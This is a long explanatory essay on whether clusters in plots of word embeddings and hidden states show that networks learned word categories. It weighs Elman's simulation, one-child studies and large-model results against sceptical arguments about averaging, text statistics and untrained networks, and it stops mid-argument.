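# t-SNE maps and dendrograms of word embeddings as evidence of learned categories

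## Word vectors, dendrograms and t-SNE maps

A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, and researchers often plot these lists to find out what the model has learned about the words. For example, *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience* (Wang, Vong and colleagues, 2023) describes a small neural network trained on transcripts of what one child's parents said to the child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers plotted 48 common words, consisting of 24 nouns such as *ball*, *kitty* and *banana*, 12 transitive verbs (verbs that take an object) such as *push* and *throw*, and 12 intransitive verbs such as *go* and *sit*. The nouns form one large group on the plot and the verbs another, and the two kinds of verb form smaller groups of their own, although the network had received no information about parts of speech. The paper concludes that one child's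 language input is enough for a network to learn to distinguish these categories.

The argument goes back at least to Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) and is still in regular use. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) includes a map of Polish words with fairly distinct regions for six parts of speech. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) treats clusters of sentences inside the language model BERT as evidence that the model's internal geometry resembles the way human speakers store sentence patterns. To judge such conclusions, readers need to know where the vectors come from and how much of their information each kind of diagram preserves.

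### How a word gets its vector

The main network in the 48-word study was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running record of what came before. It had a vocabulary of 2,350 words, each represented by a *word embedding*, a vector of 512 numbers that is the same wherever the word occurs.

At the start these numbers carry no information, because Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023) drew them at random from a normal distribution (*Appendix*). During training, the network assigns every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next at each point in an utterance. The training procedure then shifts the numbers in the network slightly so that the word the parent actually said would have received a higher probability. The training text contained 225,001 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and the best versions of the LSTM had gone through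 it 28 to 38 times.

Why should prediction bring similar words together? In this LSTM each embedding does two jobs, because Wang and colleagues used the same numbers where words enter the network and where predictions leave it. On the output side, the network condenses the preceding words into a vector h, and a candidate word w receives the score

score(w) = h · e(w) + b(w)

Here e(w) is the word's embedding, the dot means "multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products", and b(w) is a constant for that word. The network converts the scores into probabilities p(w). If w is the next word, training moves e(w) towards h by a step proportional to 1 − p(w); otherwise it moves e(w) away from h by a step proportional to p(w). Suppose *kitty* and *doggy* both often follow *where's the*. Training then pulls both embeddings towards much the same h, so they end up near each other.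 *Throw* hardly ever follows those words, so training pushes its embedding away from that h.

On the input side, the pressure comes from the words that the network has to predict when a given word is present. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, worked out how training moves an input embedding and showed that the movement depends on such statistics of the text. Two words with the same statistics therefore tend to receive much the same push. With very small starting values, the embeddings first take on the simplest statistics, and those that involve several context words at once come later. (Wang and colleagues did not start from very small values, so the order may have been different in their network.)

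This is *distributional learning*, which means learning about words from the contexts in which they occur, without definitions or grammar lessons. Yao and colleagues trace the idea to the work of the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s. Distributional learning does not require an elaborate network. Wang and colleagues also trained a simpler model, CBOW (continuous bag of words), which averages the embeddings of the words around a gap and predicts the missing word from that average. CBOW did best when given only one word on each side of the gap.

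CBOW belongs to the word2vec family of models, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical account of what this family learns. The only information that goes in is how often pairs of words occur together. The embeddings that come out capture the main patterns in a table whose entry for words i and j is approximately their pointwise mutual information,

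log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

which is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. *Kitty* and *doggy* need not occur together for their vectors to be alike. It is enough that both occur with the same other words, say *tail* and *fur*.

### Word embeddings, hidden states and categories

The vector h in the score above is a *hidden state*, the network's internal activity at one moment as it processes a word in context. In the LSTM, hidden states and word embeddings both have 512 numbers, so they are easy to confuse. But the embedding of *ball* is the same in *throw the ball* and *the ball is wet*, while the hidden state at *ball* differs. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) relies on this difference. Shuffling the words of a text only reorders their embeddings, but it would change vectors that depend on context.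 Many authors call the two kinds of vector static and contextual embeddings, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) calls the contextual kind "dynamic embeddings".

Elman made his dendrogram from the hidden states of a network with 150 hidden units and a vocabulary of 29 words. To get one vector per word, he averaged the hidden states over all occurrences of that word. The hidden states for *boy* at the beginning of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those for *boy* at the end, and averaging discards this information about context.

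The categories also come in two kinds. A *syntactic category* is a class of words that fill the same grammatical slots, such as nouns or intransitive verbs. A *semantic category* is a class of words with similar meanings, such as animals or clothing. Evidence that a model has learned one kind doesn't show that it has learned the other. For example, *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) tests a small model on 68 words that English-speaking children learn early, in six semantic categories: animals, food, body parts, clothing, vehicles and household objects. All 68 words serve as nouns in this test, so a model could separate nouns from verbs perfectly and still fail it.

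### Distance between vectors

To say that two words are close, one has to choose a measure. *Euclidean distance* is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to any number of dimensions:

d(u, v) = √[(u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²]

*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with |u| for the length of u:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors, cos(u, v), is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. Wang and colleagues made their map using the distance 1 − cos(u, v), which ranges from 0 to 2.

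The two measures can give a word different nearest neighbours. Suppose three words have the vectors u = (1, 2), v = (2, 4) and w = (2, 1). The nearest neighbour of u is w by Euclidean distance (1.41, against 2.24 for v), but v by cosine, because v points in the same direction as u (cosine 1, against 0.8 for w). De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists, note that most mapping methods use Euclidean distance by default, and advise researchers to choose a measure that suits their data.

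### What the two pictures show

A *dendrogram* is a tree that records how a clustering method merged the words, starting from single words and ending with one group. Each word sits at the tip of a branch. The position of each join along the scale shows the distance between the two groups when the method merged them. A rule called linkage defines that distance. The smaller the distance at the join where two words' branches meet, the more alike their vectors are. In Elman's tree, the verbs form one large branch and the nouns another. The noun branch divides into animate and inanimate things, and the animate branch into humans and animals. The order of the words along the edge is partly arbitrary, because swapping the two sides of any join gives the same tree.

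A *t-SNE map* is a scatter plot that places words with neighbouring vectors near one another. A setting called perplexity, unrelated to the measure of prediction quality in language modelling, fixes roughly how many neighbours count for each word. The map's axes have no meaning, and de Bodt and colleagues warn that the distance between two groups on the map does not indicate how far apart they are in the original space. Researchers often interpret this distance anyway, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of published work. Running the method again on the same data can also produce a different map. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) adds that on some datasets the map comes out the same every time but fits noise.

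### The silhouette score

Both pictures leave it to the eye to decide how separate the groups are. The *silhouette score*, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, puts a number on it. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, define it as follows. For a word i, let a(i) be its mean distance from the other words in its own group. Let b(i) be its mean distance from the words of another group, taking whichever other group gives the smallest value. Then

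s(i) = [b(i) − a(i)] / max[a(i), b(i)]

Suppose a noun lies at a mean distance of 0.70 from the other nouns and 0.90 from the verbs. Its score is (0.90 − 0.70)/0.90 = 0.22. If the distances were swapped, the noun would be closer to the verbs than to the other nouns, and its score would be −0.22. If the researcher had divided the verbs into transitive and intransitive, b(i) would be the mean distance from the nearer of those two groups.

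The average over all words gives a score between −1 and 1 for the whole grouping. Values near 1 mean tight groups far apart, values near 0 mean hardly any separation, and negative values mean that the groups overlap. The researcher has to supply the groups beforehand, so the score measures how well categories such as "noun" and "verb" fit the vectors, but does not show whether some other division would fit them better.

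### From the picture to the claim

It takes four steps to get from seeing nouns and verbs lie apart on the plot to concluding that the network has learned the two categories, and any one of those steps can fail while the others hold.

Bergam and colleagues proved that a dataset with strong clusters and one with almost none can have exactly the same t-SNE maps. Two clearly separated groups of words on a map therefore do not show how separate the groups are in the original 512 dimensions. Measuring that requires the vectors themselves, for instance by computing a silhouette score on them.

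The result also has to hold under other reasonable choices of distance and words. Wang and colleagues picked frequent words and left out verbs such as *want* and *play*, which can occur with or without an object. That is a sensible way to get a readable plot of clear cases, but the plot doesn't show where the ambiguous words would fall or whether the groups would look the same under Euclidean distance.

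For the clusters to be evidence of learned categories, training must have produced them. Word embeddings start as random numbers, so any grouping beyond chance must have arisen during training. But Elman reports a warning from Tony Plate that averaging hidden states could create clusters by itself. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same words, so their averages would resemble each other even in an untrained network. The natural check is an *untrained baseline*, the same analysis on a network that still has its initial random weights.

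Finally, the network has to use the structure. Wang and colleagues cite the linguists Tal Linzen and Marco Baroni for the point that information in a network's vectors may have no effect on what the network does. They therefore added a cloze test, in which the model fills a gap in a sentence and the researcher checks whether it puts a noun where a noun belongs. Success on this test shows that the network's predictions respect the distinction, but not whether those predictions depend on the clusters in the plot.

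Researchers interpret the same pictures in three main ways. Elman, Wang and colleagues, and Qin, Wang and Lake (2024) read the clusters as categories that the networks learned. *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input*, by Qin, Wang and Lake, reports similar clusters across six network designs and the speech addressed to three different children. A more sceptical reading attributes the clusters to the text or to the network's architecture. Plate's warning supports this reading, as does the finding of Yao and colleagues that statistics taken directly from a body of text already group related nouns. De Bodt and colleagues hold that a two-dimensional map of any data should serve only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers must then test by other means.

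## The case that the clusters are categories the network learned

Researchers who read the clusters as learned categories hold that the groupings formed during training because they helped prediction. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, summarised his 1990 simulation by saying that the network had learned to categorise words as nouns or verbs, with finer classes inside each, without being explicitly taught those classes.

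Elman and Wang's group claim that training on text alone led their networks to place the words for animals close together in their vectors, but not that the networks know what an animal is. Elman pointed out that his network had no information about the content of its categories, since nothing connected *dragon* or *bread* with anything outside the sentences. The psychologist Jay McClelland compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio. Wang's group adds that the categories in their networks are very limited in function and structure compared with human concepts.

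### Elman's simulation

Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as *woman smash plate*, from templates. One template had slots for a human noun, a verb of eating and a food noun, and the program filled each slot with a random word of the right class. The 29 words belonged to 13 partly overlapping classes. Elman joined the sentences end to end, with no marks between them, to make a sequence of about 27,500 words (the paper gives three slightly different totals).

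The network received each word as a list of 31 numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. Every word had its own position for the 1, so all the words were equally far apart, and the codes gave no hint that *cat* is more like *mouse* than like *smash*. After each word the network had to predict the next one. It was a *simple recurrent network*, in which the hidden state depends on the current word and on the previous hidden state:

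h(t) = f( W x(t) + U h(t − 1) )

Here x(t) is the code of the current word and h(t) is the list of 150 hidden values. W and U are tables of connection strengths, which training adjusts. The function f maps every value to between 0 and 1. Because h(t − 1) depends on h(t − 2), traces of earlier words can persist.

After six passes through the text, the network's error in predicting the actual next word was 0.88, only slightly better than the 1.0 it would have scored with all its outputs switched off. Because the sentences were random, the best any network could do was get the probabilities of the next word right. Elman calculated these probabilities from the text. For each position, he took all the sentences that were identical up to that point and counted what came next. If *bread* followed *woman eat* half of the time, the correct value for *bread* was 0.5. Measured against these probabilities,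 the network's error was 0.053. The mean cosine between its outputs and the probabilities was 0.916, where 1 would mean they were exactly proportional.

A network can reach this fit more efficiently by giving words such as *man* and *woman* similar hidden states than by memorising each word's continuations separately. To find out whether the network had given such words similar states, Elman froze its connections, ran the text through again and clustered the averaged hidden states.

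In the resulting tree, the verb branch divides into verbs that need an object, verbs that never take one and verbs that can go with or without one. The animals divide into large ones, such as *dragon*, and small ones. The inanimate nouns divide into breakable things, food, and things that can be the subject of a verb like *move*. These divisions closely follow the templates, where *dragon* and *monster* smash things and eat people but *cat* and *mouse* never do, and a *rock* can move but never eats, smells or thinks.

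Elman wrote the classes into the program, so he knew what a correct tree would look like, which researchers studying natural speech cannot know. But because he put the classes there himself, the simulation shows that prediction can recover classes from word order when they are present, not that ordinary speech contains them in a form a network could pick up.

Plate warned that averaging might create similarities by itself, so Elman also clustered all the individual hidden states. The tree was too large to print, but Elman reported that it had the same structure as the first one, except that each word's branch divided further into the word's separate occurrences. No occurrence of any word fell into another word's branch.

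### New words

Elman then tested the network on a word it had not been trained on. He invented the word *zog*, gave it its own input code and generated 10,000 new sentences in which *zog* replaced *man* everywhere. He ran them through the network once with its connections frozen, so it could not learn anything about *zog*. In the new tree, *zog* stood in the same relation to the other words as *man* had in the old one. Elman took this to mean that in certain contexts the network predicts *man* or something very much like it, and that people may use word order in the same way to guess what an unfamiliar word means.

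Elman left two of the 31 input positions unused during training. If *zog* took one of them, its connections still had their random starting strengths, and everything systematic in its hidden states came from the words before it. In that case, the test shows that context alone can place a word among the human nouns even when the network has learned nothing about that word, as Plate's warning would suggest.

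*Abstraction via exemplars?* (Misra and Kim, 2023) reports a more demanding test on BERT, which learns by filling gaps in sentences. The test built on an earlier experiment by Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky, in which BERT learned two invented words from one sentence each. In one case, *wug* appeared where a noun belongs and *dax* where an adjective belongs. Training changed only the embeddings of the two new words, which began as random numbers. Misra and Kim plotted the embeddings with principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the directions in which they vary most. During training, *wug* moved towards the known nouns and *dax* towards the known adjectives.

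They then reversed the procedure. They picked random points in one category's region of the plot, such as the nouns, converted each point back into a full embedding and gave it to BERT as a new word, without any training. They tested whether BERT would rank the new "noun" above the new "adjective" in gaps that call for a noun, and vice versa. Guessing would be right half the time. BERT was right 81% of the time for nouns against verbs, 93% for adjectives against adverbs and 70% for adjectives against verbs, the hardest pair.

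This is stronger evidence than Elman's tree, because Misra and Kim chose a word's position first and BERT's behaviour followed from it. For these four word classes at least, where a word lies on the map affects how the model uses it. The experiment did not cover semantic categories such as animals or clothing.

### From invented sentences to speech that children hear

Elman's sentences were much tidier than real speech. In *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, Huebner and Willits (2018) trained a simple recurrent network and an LSTM on about 5 million words from conversations with American children up to the age of three, then examined 720 nouns in 29 semantic categories. Both networks showed categories and a hierarchy among them, and the LSTM scored higher on a numerical test. But the transcripts came from 52 studies, so the networks were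 trained on speech from far more families than any one child hears.

Wang and colleagues answered this objection by training networks only on what one child heard. A camera on the child's head recorded for several hours each week. The training text contained 33,737 utterances, averaging fewer than seven tokens each. The researchers estimate that this was between 0.5% and 4% of what a child hears in the first two years. If the networks found categories in it, even a small part of one child's experience contains enough information to learn them. Wang and colleagues followed Elman's approach closely but plotted word embeddings instead of averaged hidden states, which they report gave similar results.

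The researchers' pictures of the 48 nouns and verbs look about as clear for CBOW as for the LSTM, although CBOW is given only one word on each side of the gap. The CBOW tree separates the nouns from the verbs except for *work*, which the researchers counted as an intransitive verb but which falls among the nouns, between *bread* and *book*.

The finer division, between transitive and intransitive verbs, is less clear. In the tree that Wang and colleagues printed for CBOW, the intransitive verbs are in two separate groups, one with *goes*, *going* and *coming* and the other with *come*, *walk* and *sit*. The transitive verbs *push*, *take* and *throw* lie between them, so no branch holds all the intransitive verbs and nothing else. The form of the verb seems to matter as much here as whether it takes an object.

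A second pair of pictures shows 48 nouns, six from each of eight semantic categories: animals, body parts, clothing, food and drink, household objects, places, toys and vehicles. Wang and colleagues based the categories on Wordbank, a database of young children's vocabularies. For the LSTM, most of the distinct groups correspond to one of these categories. The animals and body parts also lie in the same area of the map, which resembles the division between animate and inanimate nouns in Elman's tree. With so few words, though, the researchers could not separate animacy from the categories.

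The words *milk*, *farm* and *cow* lie close together, although they name a drink, a place and an animal. Wang and colleagues traced this group to a single picture book about a farm, which a parent read with the child. The network had evidently picked up something particular to this family. The researchers describe its semantic organisation as mostly taxonomic (by kind of thing), with some thematic influences (by situation). Whether these words group together also depends on the network. In the trees for CBOW and for a third network, an LSTM that also received frames of the child's video, *milk* lies with *water* and *bread* and well away from *cow*.

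CBOW's semantic groups are weaker overall. Clothing and body parts mostly form clusters, but many other categories are scattered. For example, *socks* lies with *shoes* and *pants*, while *sock* lies between *cup* and *bucket*. The narrow window is a likely reason, because the words right beside a noun often show whether it is singular or plural, but seldom whether it is something to wear or something to drink from. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that small windows mainly capture syntactic information.

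### More children and more kinds of network

The results from one child might partly depend on that child's parents or on the choice of networks. Qin and colleagues therefore trained six networks on each of five bodies of text. Two of the networks were LSTMs, and four were transformers, the design behind current large language models. The transformers were a small and a large version of each of two types. One type predicts the next word, as GPT-2 does, and the other fills in missing words, as BERT does. Three of the texts each contained 212,000 to 240,000 tokens of speech addressed to a single child. The other two were a Wikipedia sample of similar size and a collection of 8.2 million tokens addressed to many children.

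Qin and colleagues' t-SNE maps of syntactic categories include every word in the vocabulary that they could classify as a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, rather than 48 clear cases. The nouns and verbs form two large groups, and the adjectives and adverbs form smaller ones with some overlap. They print seven of these maps and report the same pattern for all the networks. They use the same eight semantic categories as before, with the six most frequent words of each category in each text. The printed examples, from networks trained on speech addressed to a girl called Sarah, have visible groups for body parts, clothing, animals and places.

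This is a substantial replication, mainly because the syntactic maps cover the whole vocabulary. The clusters were more distinct for Wikipedia and the large collection than for the single children, which Qin and colleagues attribute to larger vocabularies. Yet the Wikipedia networks had the lowest scores on grammar tests, which fits less well with the idea that clear clusters reflect good learning. The researchers also consider it unclear how the networks arrive at these groups and whether the networks' understanding of the categories resembles people's.

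### Large language models

Since 2025, several papers have reported similar groupings in much larger models. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) sorted the word embeddings of RoBERTa, a widely used relative of BERT, into 200 clusters. It used *k-means clustering*, which divides vectors into a number of groups that the researcher chooses beforehand. Some of the clusters contain only adjectives or only verbs, others contain words with the same ending, and many group words with related meanings. The paper takes this as clear evidence that the embeddings encode meaning, although it sets aside 74 of the 200 clusters as uninteresting.

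*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) did the same for the model OLMoE, with between 10 and 5,000 clusters. With 10 clusters, one consists of word stems such as *analys* and *correl*. The 5,000 include one for bees and honey and another with *ghost*, *devil*, *wizard* and *vampire*. Most of the clusters make sense as syntactic or semantic groups, but how fine they are depends on how many the researcher asked for.

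Maps of whole vocabularies can look much less orderly. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) includes a t-SNE map of the model Mistral Nemo's embeddings. Numbers, professions and animals tend to lie near others of their kind, but the cloud of points is mostly uniform.

The best evidence from large models comes from measuring distances between words without using maps. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) followed two open models, Pythia and OLMo, through 339 saved stages of training. At each stage, they calculated the distance between every pair of words and compared these distances with an independent standard. For parts of speech, the standard set the distance at 0 for two words of the same class and 1 for words of different classes. For meaning, it was people's ratings of how similar two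 words are.

The match with the ratings of meaning grew from random starting values and nearly reached its final level within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. In Pythia, the match with parts of speech and verb classes peaked after about 15% of training and then fell slightly. Papadimitriou and Prince also tested a random grouping of words as a baseline.

One comparison bears on whether the model has learned categories or only which words go together. *Car* and *truck* are similar, whereas *car* and *road* are related but not similar. Pythia's final embeddings correlated at 0.56 with human ratings of similarity, but only 0.21 with ratings of relatedness. For GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. Large models thus seem better than the older vectors at distinguishing shared category from mere association.

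The correlations with syntactic classes are low, however, which Papadimitriou and Prince expected because the embeddings have to encode much more than part of speech. They also could not fully separate the effects of grammar and meaning from those of word frequency. Frequent words tend to be grammatical words such as *the*, and words of similar frequency drew closer together throughout training.

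*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) offers an explanation for why such categories should form a hierarchy. It finds the main directions along which words differ in a simplified collection of children's stories, then groups words by which side of each direction they fall on. The first few directions produce broad groups, such as verbs and non-verbs, while the fifth separates present-tense action verbs from forms in *-ing*. The broad directions account for more of the pattern in the text, and according to the paper, networks learn them sooner. If the same holds for Elman's network, it probably learned the division at the top of his tree first.

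### Categories from video

*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the newest successor to the studies of single children. The study used 2,441 hours of video from cameras worn by 48 children. Its model learns to give words and images similar vectors when they occur at the same moment. It does not predict words, and it ignores word order. The paper includes a t-SNE map of 921 frequent nouns, all with close neighbours.

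Frank and colleagues also checked the groups with numbers. They took ten categories from a standard questionnaire about children's vocabulary. For each category they calculated

cohesion gap = (mean cosine between words in the category) − (mean cosine between those words and all other nouns)

and then repeated the calculation with the category labels shuffled at random. Nine of the ten categories were more coherent than the shuffled ones.

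Similar categories can therefore emerge from a quite different kind of learning, which supports the view that they are not a by-product of next-word prediction. But some of the category structure may have come not from the children's experience but from the image network the model relied on, which had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet pictures. A word2vec model trained only on the text of the same speech also reached a higher correlation with adults' ratings of how related nouns are, at 0.45 against 0.31 for the video model.

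### Why the pictures persuade

Holders of this view are most impressed that the training contained no category labels. Elman contrasted his approach with networks in which the researcher reserves a unit for a notion such as "subject" or "agent" and trains the network to activate it. That approach assumes that the notion is correct and doesn't explain where a child would get the corresponding lessons. When a network is trained to predict the next word, the word that actually follows provides the lesson. Elman thought this might also help explain how children recover from their mistakes although adults rarely correct them, because a child who silently predicts what others will say can learn from predictions that fail.

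Agreement between networks is another reason, because an accident of one network should not recur in others. Wang and colleagues calculated the distances between all 1,128 pairs of their 48 nouns and verbs in each network, then correlated these distances across networks. The correlation was 0.82 between the LSTMs with and without video, and 0.71 between the text-only LSTM and CBOW. Some of this agreement is expected because half of the words are nouns and half are verbs, so any two networks that separate them will agree to some extent. The networks also learned from the same text, so their agreement can't show whether the categories come more from the learner or from the text.

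Finally, the clusters match categories that other people created for other purposes. Linguists compiled the verb classes that Papadimitriou and Prince used, and psychologists devised the vocabulary questionnaire. The match is most convincing when researchers fix the categories before they look at the vectors. Wang and colleagues left out five of Wordbank's 13 noun categories, in part because their words did not form coherent groups. Frank and colleagues reported the category that failed along with the nine that passed, which makes their result easier to trust.

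## The case that the clusters come from the text or the network's wiring

Sceptics accept that the words in these pictures fall into sensible groups, but argue that similar groups can appear without a network learning categories. Averaging hidden states can create groups, simple counts of neighbouring words produce them without a network, and recurrent networks form clusters before training. These arguments apply much more to hidden states than to word embeddings.

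### What averaging does in an untrained network

Plate's warning, in a footnote to Elman's paper, was that averaging could create groups even without training. A toy grammar shows how this works. Suppose that every sentence consists of a noun (*cat* or *dog*) and a verb (*run* or *sleep*), chosen at random, and that the sentences follow one another without a break. A noun then always comes after a verb, and a verb after a noun. Take a recurrent network with random connections and simplify it by leaving out the function f and by letting only the current and the previous word count. The hidden state at *cat* is then

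h = r(cat) + U r(previous word)

Here r(cat) is the random vector that the untrained input connections produce for *cat*, and U is the table of recurrent connections, also random. Half of the time the previous word is *run* and half of the time it is *sleep*, so the averages are

average for *cat* = r(cat) + U [r(run) + r(sleep)] / 2

average for *dog* = r(dog) + U [r(run) + r(sleep)] / 2

average for *run* = r(run) + U [r(cat) + r(dog)] / 2

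The second term is identical for *cat* and *dog* but different for *run*. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. If each r has length 1, and U turns vectors in new directions and shrinks them to 80% of their length, the averages for *cat* and *dog* are 1.41 apart and those for *cat* and *run* are 1.62 apart. Although the network has learned nothing, a dendrogram would join *cat* to *dog* and *run* to *sleep* before it joined the nouns to the verbs, and the silhouette score would be 0.13.

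### Why clustering single occurrences does not settle the matter

Elman checked his tree of averages by clustering the individual hidden states, and the states for each word still had their own branch, so the average for a word such as *boy* is not a meaningless midpoint between widely scattered states.

But the untrained toy network passes this check too. Two occurrences of *cat* after different verbs lie 1.13 apart, while no occurrence of *cat* is closer than 1.41 to an occurrence of *dog*. The word classes also remain distinct, with occurrences of *cat* lying on average 1.61 from those of *dog* and 1.81 from those of *run*. Clustering the occurrences would give one branch per word, with the noun branches joining each other before they join the verbs, as Elman reported. The check doesn't remove the cause of the problem, because words of one class have similar contexts with or without averaging.

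The groupings of *boy* and *girl* confirm how much the preceding words matter. Elman found that occurrences at the end of a sentence grouped by similarities in the words before them. Occurrences at the beginning followed only the previous, unrelated sentence, which he described as effectively noise.

If context alone placed the invented word *zog* among the human nouns, it acted through trained connections, so training may have helped. In the toy grammar, however, a new noun would cluster with *cat* and *dog* without training.

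To answer Plate, a researcher needs to repeat the whole analysis on several untrained networks as a baseline, since any one random network may be unusual. If the untrained networks separate nouns from verbs as well as the trained one does, the separation is not evidence of learning, and if they do worse, training can explain only the difference.

Elman reported no such baseline. One is most needed for the division between nouns and verbs, because every verb in his templates directly follows a noun, while nouns follow verbs or start sentences.

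Some of the finer divisions are more likely to have been learned. In one template a human noun comes before a verb of perception, and in another it comes before a verb like *think*, which never takes an object. Only what follows the verb distinguishes these two cases, and an untrained network's hidden state contains no information about later words. Elman's tree still has a separate group for verbs without objects, so training probably contributed to it. The preceding words do offer a partial clue, though, because in the templates animals chase and eat but never think.

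### Similar trees without a network

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the simulation with the same kind of sentences, 29 words and 150 hidden units. Their network estimated next-word probabilities less accurately than Elman's, with an error of 0.2 against 0.05. They suggested that their input code, which had one unit per word, might explain the difference, but Elman's published paper describes the same type of code.

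Chater and Conkey also got a worse tree than Elman. When they averaged the hidden states for each current word, as he had, the tree separated nouns from verbs poorly and partly mixed up the classes within each. Training a network on text with clear classes therefore doesn't guarantee a clean tree.

They then grouped the hidden states by the word the network should have been predicting, so the average for *cat* came from the states just before *cat* rather than the states at *cat*. This gave a much better tree, which separated nouns from verbs and clearly separated the kinds of noun. Averaging the change that each word made to the hidden state worked about equally well.

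A better tree is not necessarily better evidence of learning, though. In the toy grammar, the states just before both *cat* and *dog* are those at *run* and *sleep*. The averages for *cat* and *dog* would therefore be identical in a long enough text, even in an untrained network. Averaging by the predicted word removes the word's own contribution and leaves only its context, so Plate's warning applies even more to this method than to Elman's.

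Finally, Chater and Conkey left out the network. For each word, they calculated from the text how likely every other word was to come next, then clustered these lists of probabilities. The resulting tree was very similar to the network's tree for the current word. They report that text statistics also matched the other two trees. For the tree by predicted word, the matching statistic was the probability of each preceding word.

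They concluded that the structure of the text, not the type of network, limited how good the clusters could be. They also predicted that a training method that traces errors back through several words instead of one, which needs more computation, would produce similar clusters, but they did not test this on the sentences.

### Categories from counts of real speech

Clustering words by their neighbours is older than Elman's network. In 1973 George Kiss took 31 words from a 15,000-word sample of mothers' speech to children and clustered them by the probabilities of the words that came after them. *Distributional Information* (Redington, Chater and Finch, 1998) reports that nouns, verbs and adjectives formed clear groups.

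Redington and colleagues applied the idea to more than 2.5 million words of adult speech recorded in children's everyday surroundings. For each of the 1,000 most frequent words, they counted how often each of the 150 most frequent words occurred in each of the two positions before and after it. This gave every word a vector of 600 counts without any prediction or training. They compared the vectors by rank correlation, which uses the order of the counts instead of their size, and built a dendrogram.

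Cutting this tree at one level gave 37 clusters, of which the 12 largest contained 910 of the 1,000 words. One held 317 words, mostly nouns, and others were mainly verbs, adjectives or prepositions. Some words were also grouped by meaning, with food words together among the nouns and groups for colours and numbers among the adjectives. Some results were odd, such as a cluster that combined conjunctions, interjections and children's names.

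Redington and colleagues used pairs of words to measure how well the clusters matched parts of speech. *Accuracy* is the share of pairs in the same cluster that belong to the same part of speech. *Completeness* is the share of pairs from the same part of speech that end up in the same cluster. For the baseline, they kept the number and size of the clusters but assigned the words at random.

| Words counted | Accuracy | Random accuracy | Completeness | Random completeness |
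|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next word | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| The two preceding words | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The preceding words were generally more informative about a word's category than the following ones. This makes Plate's warning more serious for real English, because a recurrent network's hidden states contain traces of the preceding words even before training.

Redington and colleagues also point out that the categories in Elman's network are only implicit, and that someone has to run a cluster analysis to reveal them. Part of forming the categories therefore happens outside the network. The same is true of their own counts, which become categories only when a researcher clusters them and decides where to cut the tree.

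### Whether extracting statistics is learning

Defenders of the first view can reply that none of this is evidence against learning. A network starts with no statistics of the text, and acquiring them is what distributional learning means. Chater and Conkey describe the network as successfully sampling the relevant statistic. Redington and colleagues present their counts as good news for theories of language learning, since they show that children could get useful information about word classes from a simple source.

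The match that Chater and Conkey found offers some support for learning. They compared the network's tree with one based on the probabilities of what comes after each word. An untrained hidden state can reflect the current word and the ones before it, but not what usually follows, so the network probably learned that information in training. Testing an untrained network as well would have made the case stronger, because the words before and after a given word are closely related in such simple sentences, and an untrained network might therefore have produced a similar tree.

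The text argument damages some conclusions more than others. Wang and colleagues mainly asked whether one child's language input contains enough information to distinguish nouns from verbs. A table of counts that separated them would support their answer just as well as a network. But if a researcher concludes from the clusters that a network organises words in a way that simpler methods cannot, the network has to do better than a table made from the same text.

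Two nouns can have similar vectors because they appear near similar words in the text, even if nothing in the network represents "noun" as such. Some people would call this a learned category, while others would want more, such as evidence that the network treats the nouns as a class when it makes predictions. We cannot settle which use of "category" is right by counting neighbouring words.

### Clusters before training

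The wiring argument comes from Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*. Kolen worked with the Reber grammar, a small set of rules for generating letter strings, which psychologists had used in learning experiments. Other researchers had trained recurrent networks to predict the next letter in such strings and found that the hidden states formed clusters matching positions in the grammar.

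Kolen fed an untrained network with two hidden units and random connections every string of up to eight letters from the grammar. The hidden states formed compact clumps, and a dendrogram grouped the strings by their last two letters. In this grammar the last two letters always determine the current position, so the clusters matched the grammar without any learning.

Kolen notes that a 1988 report by Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland included a cluster diagram made before training, in which the hidden states were already grouped by the most recent letter. The same researchers later attributed such clusters to training. Kolen thought training mostly changes how the output connections use clusters that are already there.

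### Why recurrent networks form clusters

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out when this happens. Their explanation applies to simple recurrent networks with small starting weights, which are common in practice.

Each word s changes the old hidden state x into a new one, f_s(x). The function that keeps hidden values between 0 and 1 never rises more steeply than 1/4. If the recurrent connections are small enough, any difference between two old states therefore shrinks when the same word arrives:

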